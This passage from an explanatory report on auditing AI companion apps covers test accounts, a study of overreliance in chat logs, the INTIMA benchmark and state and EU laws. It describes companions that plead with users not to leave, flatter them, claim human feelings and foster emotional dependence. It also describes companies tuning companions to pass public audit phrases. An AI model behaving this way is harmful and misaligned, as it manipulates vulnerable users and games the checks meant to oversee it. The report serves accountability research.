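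By month six, the companion can mention Dana's sister, her promises or the friend she is about to see. If Dana has answered earlier pleas with reassurance, the chat history contains many examples of pleading that worked, and a language model tends to continue the patterns in its text. The company may also have started sending her notifications or offering her things to buy. But a companion with 180 ordinary goodnights in its history might simply say goodnight. A test after four exchanges could overstate or understate the rate in month six.

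Auditors could use long-running test accounts to check a companion app for engineered dependence. Researchers already use fake accounts, called sock puppets, to study recommendation systems. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes accounts set up with American locations, languages and time zones, and a language model that predicted how each supposed user would react to each video. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) separates who a simulated user is from how they behave, so that an auditor can change one and keep the other the same. On a companion app, two accounts could have identical conversations except that one user mentions friends and the other has none.

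An auditor can open 20 new accounts every month from January to June, then compare the six-month-old accounts with those that are a few days old. Testing them all in June ensures that they run on the same version of the app, whose model will probably have changed since January. The six monthly batches require 420 months of subscription, or $4,200 at $10 a month. The auditor should leave the breakup test until last, since it may change how the companion behaves afterward.

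A simulated user won't become attached, and it may not write much like Dana. Volunteers who have had a companion for two years could provide some evidence from long relationships more quickly, by sending it one scripted goodbye and donating the reply. Although these volunteers would be unusual people, their companions would have a real history with them.

### Finding overreliance in real conversations

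*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li et al., November 2026) gives the most detailed method for analyzing logs. It distinguishes emotional overreliance from relational harm, since either can occur without the other. Emotional overreliance is reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship.

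The two halves of the taxonomy come from separate reviews of earlier research, one of 44 papers on overreliance and one of 69 on harm. The taxonomy lists 14 behaviors and 35 kinds of harm, with the harms grouped by whether they affect the individual, a particular relationship or someone's wider social life.

The conversations came from adults who used Character.AI or Replika and had taken part in an earlier survey of 303 users, apparently the one by Hwang and colleagues. The researchers excluded people who sent only screenshots, as well as conversations that were purely storytelling, which left 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five annotators labeled every user message in each transcript and kept the labels that a majority agreed on. Agreement was fairly good, with a median of 0.76 where 1 is perfect, but it was lowest for compulsive return (0.53).

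At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), though in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of the labeled messages. The table also gives the best F1 score that an automatic detector achieved for each behavior. F1 combines the share of the detector's flags that were right with the share of real cases it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Behavior | Times labeled | Transcripts | Best F1 |
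|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private matters | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings or decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Distress when it drops its role | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Catching its emotions | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Fear of losing it | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
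| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Distress after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Claiming that it is uniquely understanding | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Needing other people less | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two most common behaviors, sharing private matters and treating the AI as a companion, account for 62% of the labels. People do both in any close relationship, and Ruth would do them every afternoon, so the 63.2% is not a rate of overreliance. The three behaviors closest to having no alternative or being unable to stop (claims of unique understanding, needing other people less, and compulsive return) account for about 1% of the labels. Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behavior establishes a problem and that combinations matter more.

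*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides rules for coding dependency in real chatbot conversations. It codes calling the AI a friend on a separate scale for attachment. It doesn't count long conversations, or even preferring the AI to other people, as dependency if the user still has other support and functions independently. This is closer to this report's definition of dependence, but a transcript often won't show what other support someone has.

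Nguyen and colleagues found harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%). The most common kinds were negative emotions (37 of 117 labels) and dependency (19). Some cases were clear product failures, such as when a man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him and it asked for his name. Other cases are more doubtful. One woman expressed despair after a chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist she couldn't afford, but her despair had more to do with the price of therapy than with the chatbot. And because the study counts dependency as a harm, overreliance and harm overlap partly by definition.

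### How good is the detector?

The researchers ran three language models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) on their own machines so that no private conversations went to an AI company. Each behavior had its own detector, which read a message with up to five messages before and after it. Some versions received seven labeled examples, none from the user they were judging. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, at least one version met the researchers' standard, an F1 of at least 0.70 and an average of at least 0.80 across messages that did and didn't show the behavior. No version found any cases of the two rarest behaviors, which are also among the most worrying.

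These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers picked the best of many versions using the same data on which they reported the scores, and a perfect score on seven messages from four transcripts is weak evidence. More importantly, one in five messages in the test sets showed the behavior, far more than in real conversations.

If the detector for letting the AI judge one's feelings or decisions finds 93% of cases in the test sets, and 93% of its flags there are right, it must wrongly flag about 1.75% of the other messages. At those rates, it would find 81 of the 87 real cases among the study's 12,726 user messages and wrongly flag about 221 others, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong. The true share may be lower, because the researchers chose half of the negative test examples from messages showing other kinds of overreliance, which are harder to tell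 apart. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading their scores as accuracy in real use.

The data also include few long relationships. Only 63 people's files had usable dates, and half of those histories covered no more than a few hours. The average was 92 days because a few were very long. The detectors also analyze only users' messages. An auditor could use them to identify users who seem to be in trouble, but would have to analyze the companion's messages separately to learn whether the product contributed.

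### Benchmarks for companion-like behavior

Benchmarks come at the problem from the companion's side. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, wrote a test of 368 messages based on 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with ChatGPT. The messages cover 31 themes, such as giving the AI a name, grieving, being in love with it and preferring it to people. A language model called Qwen-3 then rates each reply as low, medium or high on several traits. Four of these reinforce companionship:

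- agreeing with or flattering the user
- claiming human feelings or experiences
- encouraging the user to stay in the conversation
- presenting the AI as better than people

Four others maintain boundaries, for example by directing the user to other people or declining to act human.

Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each reinforced companionship more than it maintained boundaries, with Gemma-3 doing so most and Phi-4 least. They rarely presented themselves as better than people. Claude was the most likely to resist acting human when users expressed love or friendship, but among the least likely to set boundaries when users described loneliness or grief. o3-mini set more boundaries on those messages. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable, but this fits Claude's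 results better than o3-mini's.

INTIMA covers the question about alternatives in the first table better than any other test here, because it separates replies that send users toward people from replies that compete with people. But each test is a single message with no history, and one model judged every reply. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) partly addresses this by applying INTIMA's categories to conversations in which simulated users confide in a chatbot over several messages, and by using three models as judges. All three disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of judgments, but this doesn't show that users would agree with them. These tests also don't include users who are trying to leave.

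### What the law makes companies report

Few of the laws that apply to companions require anyone to measure dependence.

| Law | What a company must measure or report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Its protocols on suicidal thoughts and its yearly number of crisis referrals | In force, with reports due from July 1, 2027 |
| California's September 2026 law on children and chatbots | Risks to children and its efforts to remove them, checked by an independent auditor | Signed |
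| New York's 2025 companion law | No regular report, but it must detect signs of suicidal thoughts | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| New York's 2026 law on minors | Whether users are adults | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | No regular report | Has applied since February 2, 2025 |
| US consumer protection law | No regular report, but courts can order companies to hand over documents | In force |

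The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires companies to report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and lets people injured by a violation sue. Companies must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, the Daily Journal notes. When companies know a user is a minor, they must suggest a break at least every three hours, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. An earlier analysis by the California Legislature describes a stricter bill, which required regular audits by independent third parties and banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement. As the law stands, a company could fully meet the reporting requirements even if most of its app's goodbyes were manipulative.

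A separate law that California's governor signed in September 2026 brought back independent audits, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law covers risks to children, so auditors may still have no right to examine how a product affects lonely adults.

New York's first companion law requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer people at risk to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

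The second law is much more useful to an auditor. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 features that companies may not offer to minors, including emotional appeals, flattery, encouragement to self-isolate, and the use of personal information shared more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session. Outsiders can test most of these. To check the rule on memory, an auditor could mention a family quarrel on Monday and see whether the companion brings it up on Tuesday. The ban on letting engagement override safety guardrails is harder to check without access to the company.

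The restrictions also apply until the company has established that a user is an adult. A New York auditor could therefore open an account without proving their age and report any banned features to the attorney general, who must run a website for complaints. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. But the law also bans claims of a personal relationship and anything else the attorney general identifies as simulating companionship. It is partly a ban on companions for children, so breaking it doesn't show that a product engineers dependence. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined.

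By September 2026, 12 states had companion chatbot laws, and nine of those laws take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Most of the 12 laws require companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependence in minors. Connecticut's law forbids companies from offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion could engage in certain harmful interactions. A published audit would make it difficult for a company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen those interactions.

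Article 5 of the EU's AI Act protects adults too. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Significant harm would be hard to show for a farewell that keeps someone chatting for another 82 seconds. A randomized removal that showed worse health or lost friendships would come much closer to meeting that requirement. EU privacy law is more practical for auditors because it entitles users to a copy of their personal data, which they can donate to researchers.

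American consumer protection law bans deceptive and unfair practices in general. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are increasingly applying older laws of this kind to AI products. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Such cases may give auditors internal documents they couldn't otherwise see.

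### Privacy, gaming and warmth

Auditors who analyze chat logs read some of the most private things people write. People who donate their logs can consent for themselves, but not for the husband or mother they complain about. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that monitoring for overreliance could become a form of surveillance. A company could use a list of users who can't leave to decide whose prices to raise.

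Auditors can avoid much of this privacy risk by starting with simulated users. When they need real conversations, the company could run an agreed detector on its own servers and release only monthly totals, while the auditor checks the detector's accuracy on a small set of donated conversations. The company would have to delete the individual results, or at least keep them away from its marketing staff. This requires some trust in the company, and an inspector with legal powers could check that the company complies more easily than a university could.

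The second objection is that companies will learn to pass the test. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) argues that research on AI audits has mostly assumed either a single audit or an honest company, but real audits recur and give companies time to adapt. INTIMA's messages and the farewell audit's materials are public, so a company could train its companion to respond graciously to "I think I'll log off now" and move the curiosity hook one message earlier, when the user first mentions being tired.

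If a company responds to an audit by removing its companion's pleas to stay from all conversations, the audit has worked. But a company may also raise its score without improving users' experience as much. Auditors can check for this by keeping some test phrases secret, changing them for each audit, and comparing the results with goodbyes in donated logs. They can also measure outcomes, such as whether users regret their conversations. These are harder to fake because a company can change how its companion says goodbye more easily than it can change how users feel afterward.

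The last objection, that audits will punish warmth, is partly right. INTIMA counts follow-up questions as a way of retaining users, and Kaffee and colleagues marked the phrase "I'm really glad to hear" as encouraging companionship. A company that wanted a perfect score could produce a companion that never asks users how they are. For Ruth, that would be a loss with no benefit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a false alarm does damage if it leads an app to interrupt a relationship that is helping someone. They argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence.

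An audit can avoid this by scoring warmth and obstruction separately. "Goodnight, I hope your sister feels better" is warm and lets Dana leave, while "Your session is still active. Are you sure?" is cold and makes leaving harder. An auditor who is unsure about a reply could show it to users and ask whether it would make leaving harder and whether they would want their own companion to send it.
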